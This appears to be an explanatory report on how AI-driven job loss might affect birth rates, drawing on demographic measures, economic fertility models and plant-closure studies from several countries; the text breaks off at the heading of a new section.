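# What fertility research predicts about birth rates under AI-driven job loss

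## How birth rates are measured and where they stand

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether people will have fewer children if AI takes over many of the jobs they now do. In demography, "fertility" means the number of children people actually have, not their biological capacity to have them. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI's own effect on births, so any prediction has to rest on research by economists and demographers on older shocks to work and income: factory closures, recessions, the decline of local industries, industrial robots and cash payments to households. None of these is quite the same as displacement by AI, but some are much closer to it than others. Displacement means losing a job because the employer closes, cuts staff or automates, not because of one's own conduct.

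### The measures

The simplest measure is the general fertility rate, the number of births in a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026), a report from the US National Center for Health Statistics, puts it at 53.1 for 2025, 23% below 2007. The rate's weakness is that it depends on how women are spread across that age range. If a large generation moves from its early thirties into its early forties, the rate drops even if women of each age have children at the same pace as before.

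The total fertility rate (TFR) avoids this problem. It is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and, at each age, gave birth at the rate recorded for women of that age in a single year.

| Age of mother | Births per 1,000 women, 2024 | Births per 1,000 women, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–14 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 15–19 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| 20–24 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
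| 25–29 | 89.5 | 85.6 |
| 30–34 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| 35–39 | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| 40–44 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 45 and over | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The rates for 2025 add up to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each age group, so multiplying the sum by five gives 1,574 births per 1,000 women, or a TFR of 1.57. To Vima reported that the Wall Street Journal reached the same figure from the same data. The same calculation with the 2024 column gives 1.60.

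The birth rates that apply to a woman over her life come from many different years, not a single one. An American who was 20 in 2025, for example, will turn 35 in 2040, and the rate for 35-year-olds that year will apply to her. Completed fertility is the average number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) argue that it is a better guide than single-year rates to why births have fallen. However, the completed fertility of women who were 25 in 2026 will not be known until the mid-2040s at the earliest.

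The two measures can differ widely. Germany's TFR was 1.32 in 2025, while German women born in 1976 had 1.58 children on average, according to Statement's *German Fertility Rate Falls to Lowest Level Since 2006* (2026), a news report on official figures. Those women had most of their children in the 2000s and early 2010s. The gap may reflect both a real fall in family size since then and a change in when women have children, but the two numbers alone are not enough to separate these effects.

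Replacement level is the TFR at which a generation replaces itself, about 2.1 where few people die young. Two children replace two parents, and the extra tenth makes up for the slight surplus of boys at birth and for girls who die before they can have children. The level is higher in countries with low life expectancy (Goldin, *The Downside of Fertility*, 2025). A country below replacement may not shrink right away. Italy's population held steady at about 58.9 million in 2025 because net immigration of 296,000 offset an almost equal excess of deaths over births, according to *Demographic Indicators* (2026) from Istat, the national statistical office.

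Researchers call the number of children a person already has their parity. They often analyse first, second and third births separately because deciding whether to start a family is different from deciding whether to have a third child. A shock to employment could delay a couple's first birth but prevent a third.

### How postponement lowers the rate

Postponement means having a child later than planned. It lowers this year's total fertility rate even if every woman eventually has as many children as she would have had anyway.

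If women in a country have an average of 1.8 children over their lifetimes, the TFR is 1.8 as long as the average age at birth stays constant. If that age rises by 0.1 year every year, births are delayed by about five weeks over any twelve months, so a calendar year contains only nine-tenths of a year's worth of births. The TFR falls to 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62, even though women still have 1.8 children on average, and returns to 1.8 once the average age stops rising.

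The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed in 1998 to run this reasoning backwards:

adjusted TFR = observed TFR ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the rise in the average age at birth over the year, measured in years. In the example, 1.62 ÷ 0.9 recovers the 1.8. Bongaarts and Feeney made the calculation separately for first births, second births and so on, then added the results, because the overall average age can change even when couples don't change the age at which they have each child. If fewer couples have a third child, for instance, births late in life become rarer and the average age falls.

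Italy is close to the textbook case. Istat put the average age at birth at 32.6 years in 2024 and 32.7 in 2025, with a TFR of 1.14 in 2025. Dividing by 0.9 to adjust for the delay gives about 1.27. This estimate is rough because it groups all births together and because the ages are rounded. The actual rise in age could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.2 years, which would put the adjusted rate between 1.14 and 1.43. Even the top of that range is far below replacement. Steady delay also doesn't explain a TFR that keeps falling, because it lowers the rate by a constant proportion. For delay alone to account for Italy's drop from 1.18 to 1.14 in a single year, the annual rise in the average age at birth would have had to increase from 0.10 to about 0.13 years.

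The American table shows why averaging the adjustment over several years is safer than relying on a single year. Weighting the midpoint of each age group by its birth rate gives an average age at childbearing of about 30.05 in 2024 and 30.25 in 2025, and so an adjusted TFR of nearly 2.0, which is hard to believe. Births to women aged 25 to 29 hardly changed between the two years (990,817 and then 986,726), but their birth rate fell by more than 4%, so the estimated number of women in the group must have risen by about as much. The fall in the rate probably reflects revised population estimates more than any change in women's decisions.

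The formula also assumes that women of all ages delay by the same amount, and it cannot show whether the delayed births will ever happen. Some never will. Goldin writes of women with careers who delay, "often too long", and Kearney and Levine find that later childbearing and rising childlessness together are pulling down completed fertility in rich countries. So if many people lost their jobs to AI and the TFR then fell, the early figures would look the same whether couples were waiting to have a child or had given up on having one.

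### Where the rates stand

Birth rates were falling long before generative AI reached the general public in late 2022. Goldin dates below-replacement birth rates in the United States and Europe to the mid-1970s, with further declines after the 2007–2009 recession. According to Istat, the TFR fell from 1.57 in 2010 to 1.34 in 2024 across the European Union, and from 2.03 to 1.61 in France, long one of the more fertile countries in Europe.

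Sweden has kept birth statistics since the mid-eighteenth century. Its TFR rose to 1.98 in 2010 and then fell to 1.42 in 2025, the lowest on record (Markstedt 2026). The number of births, 97,500, was only the lowest in 23 years, according to Statistics Sweden's *Swedens population 2025* (2026). The count and the rate can set different records because the count also depends on how many potential parents there are. Istat calculates that if Italian women had had children at the French rate in 2024, Italy would have recorded 494,000 births instead of 370,000. That is still well below France's 664,000, because France has larger generations of childbearing age.

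Italy recorded 355,772 births in 2025, 3.8% fewer than the year before, according to the final count in Istat's *Natalità e fecondità della popolazione residente* (2026). Births were also low in the first seven months of 2026, according to Avvenire's *Nascite in caduta libera, l’Italia non inverte la rotta* (2026). In Japan, births to Japanese citizens fell in 2025 to their lowest number since records began in 1899, and the total fertility rate (TFR) also fell to a record low, according to Jiji Press's *Japan 2025 Births Hit Record Low of 671,000* (2026).

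China had the steepest drop, with births falling 17% from 9.54 million in 2024 to 7.92 million in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern era low in 2025* (2026). Only an upper bound is available for China's TFR. Kearney and Levine list China, South Korea and Singapore among the East Asian countries where the TFR is now at or below one.

South Korea is the exception, with a TFR that has risen for two years in a row since 2023, when it was 0.72, then the lowest in the world, according to BusinessWorld's *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*. Births grew by 6.7% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), though women now give birth at 33.8 on average and the TFR is still well under half of replacement.

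| Country | TFR, 2025 | Births, 2025 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.57 | 3,606,400 | calculated from Hamilton and colleagues |
| Sweden | 1.42 | 97,500 | Markstedt; Statistics Sweden |
| Italy | 1.14 | 355,772 | Istat; Istat |
| Japan | 1.14 | 671,236 (citizens only) | Jiji Press |
| South Korea | 0.80 | 254,300 | The Korea Times |
| China | 1.0 or lower (year not stated) | 7.92 million | Kearney and Levine; Caixin Global |

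Birth rates are already falling in most of these countries, so a further fall in the late 2020s would not by itself be evidence that AI was responsible. AI could also have an effect in a country where the rate rises, as it has in South Korea.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Comparing workers who lost their jobs with workers who kept them can overstate the effect of job loss on births, because employers do not lay people off at random. The people they let go may have worse health, less schooling or shakier relationships, all of which also affect births. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of workers who kept their jobs have a child within two years, against 8% of workers who lost theirs. If only 9% of the laid-off workers would have had a child had they stayed employed, the job loss accounts for one percentage point of the four-point gap.

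People also choose jobs with children in mind. A woman who wants three children may take a public-sector post with predictable hours and long parental leave over a better-paid one without them. She ends up with a safe job and a large family, but the job did not cause the family's size. Pregnancy can also affect employment, as when a woman leaves work because she is pregnant. A comparison of births between occupations that AI can largely take over and those it cannot would have both problems.

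Researchers can't assign job loss at random, so they study plant closures, which come close because the most capable employees lose their jobs along with the least capable. They compare workers whose workplace shut with similar workers whose workplace did not, matching them on things like age, earnings and existing children, and then follow births in both groups for some years. If the two groups were having children at the same rate before the closure, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the closure. The comparison is imperfect, since some people hear rumours and leave early. A bigger limitation for predicting the effects of AI is that these studies measure what happens when one workplace shuts while others go on hiring. If AI displaced people across a whole occupation, those who lost their jobs would have fewer places to go, and those who kept them might be frightened enough to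 put off having children too. A comparison between the two groups would then miss part of the effect.

Comparing regions captures more of the indirect effects of job loss. Researchers compare births in places where an industry shrank with births in places where it did not. They count births among all residents, including people who never worked in the industry but whose wages, customers or marriage prospects depended on it. Migration can distort the results. If young couples leave a declining town, its births fall even if the couples have just as many children elsewhere. The comparison also can't show the effect of anything that hits all regions equally, such as a change in national benefits or mood. That would matter for AI software, which can reach every region at about the same time.

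Regions can also differ for reasons that affect births directly. Factories may buy robots because business is booming, and a boom may itself encourage people to have children. To separate cause from correlation, researchers use an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation in robot purchases. One candidate is the pace at which the same industries bought robots in other countries, which should reflect what the machines can do rather than how well a particular town is doing. Researchers predict each region's robots from its mix of industries and the foreign trend, then relate births only to the predicted part. If regions with a high prediction got two more robots per 1,000 workers than the rest and had one birth fewer per 1,000 women, the estimate is half a birth fewer per 1,000 women for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. The method assumes that the foreign trend affects local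 births only through local robots, and no one can fully test that assumption.

Many studies that follow individuals report a hazard ratio, which is how much an exposure, such as job loss, multiplies the chance of an event at any moment. A ratio of 0.90 means the chance is 10% lower, which is not the same as 10% fewer children. For example, if childless women each have a 1% chance of a first birth in any month and job loss cuts that to 0.9%, then after five years 45% of those who kept their jobs and 42% of those who lost them will have had a child. If these monthly chances held for twenty years, the shares would be 91% and 89%, though in reality fertility declines with age. Most of the effect in this example is delay, and a study that stopped after five years could not show how much of the gap would later close.

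## Why losing work could lower or raise births

Losing a job takes away income, which makes a child harder to afford, but it also frees up time to look after one. Economists call the change in births that comes from having more or less money the income effect. The substitution effect is the change that comes from parents giving up more or less pay when they spend time on children. After a job loss, the income effect tends to lower births and the substitution effect tends to raise them.

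### The budget model

The standard model goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *An Economic Analysis of Fertility* (1960), which treated children as something parents want for its own sake and pay for over many years, like a house or a car. Becker expected richer parents to have slightly more children and to spend much more on each. He mentioned the value of parents' time only in passing, but later versions of the model made it central.

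Suppose one parent does all the childcare. She has T units of time and earns w for each unit she works, and the household has other income y, such as her partner's pay. Each child costs p in goods and takes up t units of her time. If she worked every available hour, the household would have wT + y, its "full income". The full cost of a child is p + wt, because she could have earned wt in the time it takes. Under the Cobb–Douglas preferences common in textbooks, the household devotes a fixed share a of its full income to children, whatever they cost:

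births = a × (wT + y) ÷ (p + wt)

A lower wage reduces both full income and the cost of a child. Births fall if full income shrinks by the larger proportion, which happens only if pT is greater than ty. So a wage cut tends to lower births where children cost mainly money and the household lives mainly on this parent's wage, and to raise them where children cost mainly time and there is plenty of other income. Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2010) show in *Fertility Theories* that, at the extremes, a wage cut lowers births if there is no other income and children cost any goods at all, and raises them if children cost only time and there is other income.

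The table sets T = 1, t = 0.3 and p = 30.

| Situation | w | y | Full income | Cost of a child | Births (index) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 100 | 45 | 100 |
| Wage falls | 20 | 50 | 70 | 36 | 87.5 |
| Wage falls, cash replaces the lost 30 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 36 | 125 |
| High other income | 50 | 150 | 200 | 45 | 200 |
| High other income, wage falls | 20 | 150 | 170 | 36 | 212.5 |

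When the woman's wage falls from 50 to 20, full income drops by 30% but the cost of a child drops by only 20%, so births fall by an eighth. If a payment of 30 then restores full income, births end up a quarter higher than at the start, because her lower wage still reduces the cost of a child. The payment slightly overcompensates her, since she would have spent some of that time on childcare and not earned the full 30. If her other income is 150, ty (45) exceeds pT (30), and the same wage cut raises births by about 6%. The inputs are arbitrary, so the 25% rise is not a forecast for a country that replaces lost wages with cash.

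If her partner's pay falls by 30 instead and her wage stays at 50, the index drops to 70. His job loss lowers the index more than hers does because it leaves the cost of her time unchanged. This assumes he does no childcare. If he would look after the child while out of work, his job loss has a substitution effect too.

Cash always raises births in this model, but how much depends on the form of the payment. A household that spends a third of its full income on children will also spend a third of any unconditional cash on them. A child-linked payment, which depends on having or raising a child, instead lowers p, the price of a child. For the same total outlay, it leads to three times as many extra births.

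### What the model leaves out

American families in which the husband earned more have tended to have fewer children, the opposite of what the simple model predicts. Among women born between 1826 and 1960, Jones and Tertilt found in earlier work that families with 10% more income, judged by the husband's occupation, had about 3% fewer children, and about 2% fewer in the most recent generations. Becker attributed this to unequal knowledge of contraception. Jones and colleagues consider two other explanations. Couples may readily substitute other kinds of consumption for children when children become more expensive, so the substitution effect can outweigh the income effect even without other income. Or people who want large families may invest less in their careers and therefore earn less. If such differences in preferences explain the correlation, it is little help in predicting what a given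 couple would do if their income fell.

Parents also partly choose the cost p. As Heckman (2021) explains in lecture notes on Becker's theory, a rise in income can reduce the number of children if parents spend so much more on educating each one that another becomes too expensive. If income fell, parents could spend less on each child instead of having fewer.

The economist James Duesenberry doubted that parents have this much freedom. In a comment published with Becker's paper, he suggested that nobody in the room felt able to choose between two children who went to university and four who stopped after high school. A couple who lose income but still want to send all their children to university can only have fewer children or spend less on something else.

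### Temporary and permanent losses

The formula treats life as a single period. In a model with many periods, the effect of an income loss also depends on how long it lasts and whether the household can borrow. *The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions* (Huttunen and Kellokumpu, 2012) summarises the theory. A couple who can borrow freely have no reason to change their plans because of a short spell of low income, but a couple who cannot may wait until their income recovers. A permanent loss changes completed fertility.

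Over thirty years, the first household in the table would have a full income of 3,000. Losing 30 a year for two years would cost it 60, or 2% of that, while losing 30 a year throughout would cost it 30%. The loss from displacement often falls between the two, since many of the studies Huttunen and Kellokumpu cite find that earnings stay low for years afterwards.

A short spell out of work could even bring a birth forward, because a parent gives up less pay by having a child during that spell than after it. Expected wages also affect timing. In the model Costanzo (2025) uses to study automation in *Robots, jobs, and optimal fertility timing*, women delay having a child if they expect to give up less pay by having one later, and have one sooner if they expect their careers to improve. A woman who expects a machine to take over her job in five years would therefore have a reason to wait, even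 if her pay today is unaffected.

Becker saw reasons for and against postponing a birth in a slump. One reason not to wait is that parents spread the cost of a child over many years, so they need little money at the outset. Another is that conception and pregnancy took nineteen months on average, by his estimate, so the slump might be over before the child was born. But a child has no resale value if money runs short, which is a reason to wait.

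### Uncertainty about future work

Because having a child is irreversible, the fear of losing income can delay births before any income is lost. Sommer (2014), in *Fertility Choice in a Life Cycle Model with Idiosyncratic Uninsurable Earnings Risk*, built a model in which every child requires a minimum of time and money, households can borrow only a limited amount, and the risk of infertility rises with age. Young couples who face a high risk of a lasting drop in pay put off having a child, because a child would take up savings and working hours they would need if their pay fell. They plan to have children later, but some become infertile first. When Sommer raises the typical size of lasting earnings shocks from about 12% to about 21%, births per household fall from 2.4 to 1.9 and the average age at first birth rises by 3.2 years.

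Infertility accounts for a good part of the fall in births. If the typical shock grows from 15% to 21%, births fall from 2.2 to 1.9, or about 14%. Without infertility in the model, they fall from 2.8 to 2.6, or about 7%. Both versions compare societies that have always lived with a given level of risk, so they can't show what would happen in the first few years after risk rose.

Uncertainty about work matters much less in Costanzo's simulations than in Sommer's. Greater uncertainty barely changes the age at first birth, while changes in the cost of a mother's time affect it strongly. Costanzo based these changes on how survey respondents expected automation to affect jobs, which may be a milder shock than the one Sommer simulated.

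*A reflection on economic uncertainty and fertility in Europe* (Vignoli, Guetto and colleagues, 2020) argues that couples decide whether to have a child by relying on a story about their future, rather than by calculating the child's future costs and benefits as Becker's model assumes. In this account, people piece the story together from their parents, their friends and the media. Two people on the same temporary contract may decide differently because one expects the economy to grow and the other expects it to shrink. If so, news of layoffs could lower births even among people who keep their jobs.

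People also differ in what they consider necessary before having a child. Those whose parents had secure jobs for life may see a permanent contract as the minimum. Vignoli and colleagues suggest that this applies more in southern Europe than in Britain, where job protection has long been weaker.

The weakness of this account is that it fits almost any result unless researchers find out beforehand which story people believe. People can have children despite uncertainty or hold back because of it. An older theory, which Vignoli and colleagues attribute to Friedman and others, predicts more births because a woman with poor job prospects may choose motherhood as an "alternative career" that makes her life more predictable.

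### Careers, couples and readiness for parenthood

A parent who loses her job but wants to return to her career may give up a lot of future income by staying home with a child, because skills lose value during a break. The budget model assumes instead that a parent without a job gives up little income by spending time on a child. Adda, Dustmann and Stevens (2017), in *The Career Costs of Children*, studied West German women who had trained as apprentices. After adjusting for changes in hours, occupation and firm size, they found that daily pay was about 11% lower after a one-year break and about 19% lower after three years. In jobs with mainly analytical or interpersonal tasks, such as bank clerk, the three-year loss was about 22%, compared with 14% in routine jobs. These averages compare women who took breaks of different lengths, and those who stay away longer may differ in other ways.

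A woman who has a baby soon after losing her job risks turning a short break from work into a long one. Huttunen and Kellokumpu add that she may expect employers to be wary of hiring a pregnant woman or the mother of a small child. They expect the problem to be worse for highly educated women, whose skills are thought to become outdated faster, though they also tend to find new work sooner. All of this assumes she has a career to return to. If AI had taken over her whole occupation, having a baby would not further harm her prospects in it, and she would give up less income by taking time to care for the child.

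Losing a job can also break up a couple or keep one from forming. In *Job loss and births. A couple-level study of Norwegian plant closures*, Tyagi, Brini and Vignoli cite research finding that insecure work makes men less desirable as partners and that men's unemployment raises the risk of separation, especially where people expect men to be the breadwinners. Studies that follow only existing couples will miss men who never find a partner.

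Even in a stable couple, a job may matter for more than its pay. In one view, which Tyagi and colleagues trace to the sociologist Valerie Oppenheimer's 1988 work and to later writers, couples base decisions about children on their joint economic security. Both partners' jobs then count toward being ready for parenthood, so losing either one should lower births by a similar amount. But if people still judge fathers by whether they can provide, and accept a mother at home more easily than a father without work, a man's job loss should lower births more.

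### What each account predicts

| Account | A woman loses her job | A man loses his job | The household receives cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget model, mother does the childcare | Could fall or rise | Births fall | Births rise |
| Damage to careers | Births fall, most where skills date fast | Little change | Little change |
| Uncertainty | Births fall, also among people who keep their jobs | The same | Births rise if the income is secure and lasting |
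| Both jobs as a condition for parenthood | Births fall | Births fall by a similar amount | Little change unless money can stand in for a job |
| Men as breadwinners | Smaller fall | Larger fall, partly because fewer couples form or last | Little change unless it restores his standing |

A rise in births after women lose their jobs would support the substitution effect, although Friedman's theory also predicts it. A fall is harder to interpret because every account allows for one. Comparing women's job losses with men's narrows the possible explanations, which is one reason to study plant closures couple by couple. If births fall more after the woman's job loss than after the man's, lost income is unlikely to be the main cause, because the man's job loss has an income effect without the offsetting substitution effect.

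Tyagi and colleagues propose two more ways to separate the effect of money from that of uncertainty. If money explains the effect of job loss on births, that effect should shrink once researchers account for household income afterwards, and it should be about the same in recessions and in better years. If uncertainty matters more, the effect should be larger in a recession. The recession test is weaker than it seems because, as Huttunen and Kellokumpu point out, people who lose their jobs in recessions also lose much more income. A one-off cash payment is a cleaner test of the income effect, since it gives a household more money without anyone losing a job.

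## What plant closures do to the births of the workers they displace

Women who lose their jobs when a workplace closes usually go on to have slightly fewer children than similar women who keep their jobs. In Austria and Finland, where researchers followed them longest, the shortfall is roughly two to four births per 100 women. The effect of men's job loss varies more from country to country.

### Career jobs in Austria

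*Clash of Career and Family* (Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer, 2008) used social security records to follow Austrian women aged 18 to 35 whose employers closed between 1990 and 1998. It compared them with a sample of women of the same ages whose firms stayed open for at least two more years. Women in both groups had worked for their firm for at least a year. The study excluded women who were already pregnant when the firm closed, which left 8,401 observations of displaced women and 212,738 of other women.

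Before the closures, the two groups had children at the same rate. Their birth rates began to diverge about nine months afterwards, which suggests that few women expected the closure far in advance. Over six years, the displaced women had an average of 0.39 children and the others 0.43. After different adjustments for differences between workers and firms, the shortfall was 0.021 to 0.040 births per woman, or about 5–9%. Adjusting for the type of firm put it near the bottom of that range. In the version published in 2012, Del Bono and colleagues put the overall effect at 5–10%.

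The average hides large differences between groups of women. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Group of displaced women | Change in births per 100 women over six years | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Childless | −4.4 | −6.2 to −2.6 |
| Already mothers | +0.5 | −2.0 to +3.0 |
| White-collar | −3.6 | −5.2 to −2.0 |
| Blue-collar | −0.1 | −3.0 to +2.8 |
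| Lowest-paid third | −0.4 | −2.8 to +2.0 |
| Middle third | −3.2 | −5.7 to −0.7 |
| Highest-paid third | −5.2 | −7.7 to −2.7 |

Del Bono and colleagues attribute this pattern to career concerns. In their model, pay rises quickly during the first years with an employer and then levels off, and mothers gain experience more slowly than other workers. A woman displaced by a closure has to start again with a new employer, and having a child in those early years would cost her the most future pay, so she waits. She may also delay having a child until she finds a new job, since employers can be wary of mothers. Women in blue-collar jobs had less of a career to protect because those jobs offered few promotions.

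The data only partly fit this model. It assumes that a woman starts her new job at the bottom of the pay scale, but displaced women who found work earned almost as much as working women in the comparison group. If careers explain the drop in births, the women must have worried mainly about their prospects, not their current pay.

More than two-thirds of the displaced white-collar women moved straight to another job. *Fertility and economic instability* (Del Bono, Winter-Ebmer and Weber, 2014) examines whether the missing births were due to the closure itself or to the time some women then spent unemployed. Comparing displaced women who became unemployed with those who did not would be misleading, because a woman who plans to have a child soon may not look very hard for a job. The paper instead uses the fact that unemployment in Austria depends heavily on the season and the industry. If unemployment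 lowered births, women whose firms closed at a bad time for finding work should have had fewer children than women whose firms closed at a good time.

The closure itself lowered births by about 0.04 per woman over six years, while the estimated effect of becoming unemployed was slightly positive and not statistically significant. The authors conclude that unemployment as such does not reduce births, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish that. In their main analysis, the 95% confidence interval for unemployment runs from about 0.09 fewer births per woman to 0.18 more, so it includes a reduction twice as large as the one they attribute to the closure.

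### His job and hers in Finland

The Austrian records contained nothing about the women's partners, but Finnish records link spouses, so Huttunen and Kellokumpu could compare a man's job loss with a woman's. They studied couples in which one partner lost a job to a plant closure between 1991 and 1993, when Finland's unemployment rate rose from 3% to 17% in less than four years. The women were 20 to 40 years old. They compared these couples with similar couples who had not gone through a closure, and followed them for eleven years.

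Huttunen and Kellokumpu (2016) found that couples had three fewer children for every 100 women who lost their jobs. They had estimated four in their working paper. The drop came mainly from highly educated women, who had about five fewer children per 100, and from women over 27.

Men's job loss had no effect on births, although it reduced family income more than women's job loss did. In the second year after the closure, family income including benefits was about 7% lower if the man had lost his job and about 4% lower if the woman had. A man's job loss also slightly raised the risk of divorce, which by itself should have lowered births.

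Some of the Finnish shortfall may have existed before the closures. In the working paper's yearly estimates, women who later lost their jobs were 0.5 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to give birth three years before the closure, and 0.4 points less likely two years before. Together, the yearly estimates for the period before the closure amount to about one fewer birth per 100 women. The plants may already have been in trouble, or the women may have differed from the comparison group in ways the authors could not adjust for.

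### First and second births in Norway

Conditions in Norway were nearly the opposite of those in Finland's slump. Between 2005 and 2014, unemployment stayed below 5%, and generous benefits replaced much of the pay that people lost. Tyagi and colleagues compared couples in which one partner's workplace closed during those years with couples in which neither partner's did. In both groups, both partners had earned income the year before. The study included 159,104 childless couples and 182,981 couples with one child, and the researchers counted conceptions over the next three years that led to a live birth.

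When the woman's workplace closed, a childless couple's chance of conceiving a first child fell by 1.82 percentage points, or 4.6%, though this estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). A closure at the man's workplace had no clear effect on first births, which matches what Tyagi (2024) found for Norwegian men in an earlier working paper. Among couples with one child, a closure at the man's workplace lowered the chance of a second child by 2.01 percentage points, or 3.7%, while a closure at the woman's workplace had no clear effect.

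Adjusting for household income in the year of the closure changed the results little. The effect of the woman's job loss on first births grew to 2.16 points and became statistically significant, while the effect of the man's job loss on second births shrank to 1.85 points. Income that year therefore seems to explain none of the first effect and less than a tenth of the second. However, the adjustment used only whether a couple was in the bottom, middle or top third of incomes, so it would miss a loss that left them in the same third, or any loss in later years.

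The drop in first births faded over five years, which suggests that couples were mostly postponing births. Norwegian parents qualify for earnings-related leave through recent work, so a woman who has lost her job may want to requalify before having a child. This can't explain the Austrian result, because the women in those samples had already qualified for leave benefits and could keep that right while registered as unemployed.

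The drop in second births lasted through all five years. It was largest among couples with low or middle incomes, while couples in the top third showed no effect. It was also largest where the man had earned about 15% to 65% of the household's income, and smaller where he had earned a larger share. This suggests that his job loss mattered most to couples who relied on both incomes.

These figures cover everyone whose workplace closed, including people who found a new job at once. In the year after the closure, the share of affected women in private-sector work fell only from 67% to about 60%, and the share of men from 72% to 68%. The effect on people who spent time out of work could be larger. As worded, the study's definition of a closure includes only cases in which more than two-thirds of the workforce moved to a single new plant of the same firm, whereas the Austrian and Finnish studies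 exclude such mass moves. This is probably a wording error, but if it is not, most of the "displaced" workers stayed with the same employer.

### Good times and bad in western Germany

A closure may affect births more when other jobs are hard to find. Hofmann, Kreyenfeld and Uhlendorff (2017) tested this in *Job Displacement and First Birth over the Business Cycle*, which studied childless western German women aged 25 to 40 between 1978 and 2003. They counted a woman as displaced if she had worked at a firm for at least a year and a half and left when it was closing or cutting more than 30% of its staff.

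Across the whole period, job loss lowered the chance of a first pregnancy by 24% in the first year and by 6% over five years. The gap in percentage points hardly changed, staying between 1.2 and 1.7, so the women who lost their jobs did not catch up. The percentage effect shrank only because the share of women in the comparison group who had become pregnant rose from 7% after one year to 26% after five. Only the first-year effect was statistically significant, so the later figures are uncertain.

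In downturns the gap widened from 2.0 points after one year to 3.2 points, or 13%, after five. In upturns job loss had no significant effect. The difference between downturns and upturns was statistically significant after three and four years, and it remained when the authors adjusted for the kinds of women who lost jobs in each. The authors think displaced women put off having a child for longer in a downturn because it is harder to find a job as good as the old one. But income losses are also larger in recessions, and the German records did not include household income, so the authors could not separate the two explanations.

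### Other countries

The German records also lacked information on partners. According to Tyagi and colleagues, Di Nallo and Lipps (2023) studied couples in Germany and the United Kingdom and found that a woman's job loss lowered the chance of a birth by four percentage points, while a man's lowered it slightly. Couples with low and middle incomes reacted more strongly than richer ones. This matches the Norwegian results for second births but not the Austrian finding that the best-paid women reacted most.

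Denmark is the exception. Tyagi and colleagues report that Andersen and Özcan (2021) found women's job loss slightly raised first births there, while men's unemployment slightly lowered them. Either a strong substitution effect or Friedman's idea of motherhood as an alternative career could explain the rise among women.

American studies have concentrated on husbands. Lindo (2010) found that births rose in the years immediately after a husband lost his job, then fell between the third and eighth years. By the eighth year, total births were slightly lower than they would otherwise have been, but Huttunen and Kellokumpu note that the difference was not statistically significant once Lindo controlled for fixed differences between individuals. Amialchuk (2011), using the same household survey, found that a husband's job loss reduced or delayed first and third births but not second births, the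 reverse of the Norwegian pattern for men.

| Country | Births measured | After a woman's job loss | After a man's job loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | All, over 6 years | 5–9% fewer | Fewer, by slightly less |
| Finland | All, over 11 years | 3 fewer per 100 women | No effect |
| Norway | First, over 3 years | 4.6% fewer | No clear effect |
| Norway | Second, over 3 years | No clear effect | 3.7% fewer |
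| Western Germany, downturns | First, over 5 years | 13% fewer | Not studied |
| Western Germany, upturns | First, over 5 years | No clear effect | Not studied |
| Germany and UK | Any | 4 points lower | Slightly lower |
| Denmark | First | Slightly more | Slightly fewer |
| United States | All, over 8 years | Not studied | No clear effect in total |

The Austrian result for men comes from a small check on the main study, which Huttunen and Kellokumpu describe. The percentages in the table are not directly comparable. The Finnish effect of three births per 100 women is a small share of all the children a woman has, and Hofmann and colleagues put it at 1.8% after eleven years. The Austrian percentages are larger partly because they are based only on children born after the closure.

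### Money, careers and uncertainty

Lost income is probably not the main reason women's job loss lowers births in these countries. In Finland, men's job loss cost families more income than women's but had no effect on births, and in Norway, adjusting for income did not reduce the effect on first births. Income probably plays some part in second births, since mainly poorer Norwegian couples had fewer second children after the man lost his job.

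But these studies cover only small losses of household income. Finnish women's own earnings were 22% lower in the second year after a closure, but benefits and their partners' pay limited the fall in family income to about 4%. Even the 7% fall after a man's job loss is much smaller than the 30% drop in the budget model's worked example. Couples who do not react to losing a twentieth of their income might still react to losing a third of it.

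Everywhere except Denmark, the substitution effect was also weaker than the forces working against it, though it may have kept births from falling further.

Careers and uncertainty are harder to separate. The larger effects among well-paid Austrian women and highly educated Finnish women point to careers, because a general fear about the future should have affected blue-collar women too. But blue-collar women in Austria often changed jobs even when no firm closed, so a closure may have alarmed them less. In Germany, the effect was larger during downturns, which fits both explanations. In Norway, the man's job loss reduced second births by a statistically significant amount only from 2010 onwards, after the financial crisis, but the estimate for earlier years was not very different. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure uncertainty but inferred it from the part of the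 effect that income does not explain.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when births are separated by parity. A study that combined first and second births in Norway would have found a modest effect for both partners and missed the difference between them. Some disagreement remains even then, because women's job loss lowered births only among childless women in Austria but had a stronger effect in Finland on women who already had one child.

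The findings also depend on the length of follow-up. Norwegian data show fewer first births over three years, but over five years they suggest that couples postponed many of these births. Only the Finnish study followed women long enough to show much about completed fertility. The women over 27, who accounted for most of the drop, were at least 38 when it ended, while the youngest women in the sample were 31 and could still have caught up.

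Huttunen and Kellokumpu suggest that American couples may react more to a husband's job loss than Finnish couples because Americans pay more for health care and higher education. This is plausible, but the American effect is uncertain. Differences in welfare states also can't easily explain why Denmark differs from Norway and Finland, since all three countries have generous welfare states.

The choice of workers may also affect what these studies find. Researchers usually require a minimum period with the employer to make sure they are studying people with a job to lose, and the German study also left out women under 25. Hofmann and colleagues cite research on Danish and German women in which unemployment raised first births at young ages and lowered them at older ones. Closure studies that concentrate on settled workers could therefore find a fall in births even if births rose among younger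 women with weaker ties to work.

### If there is no similar job to find

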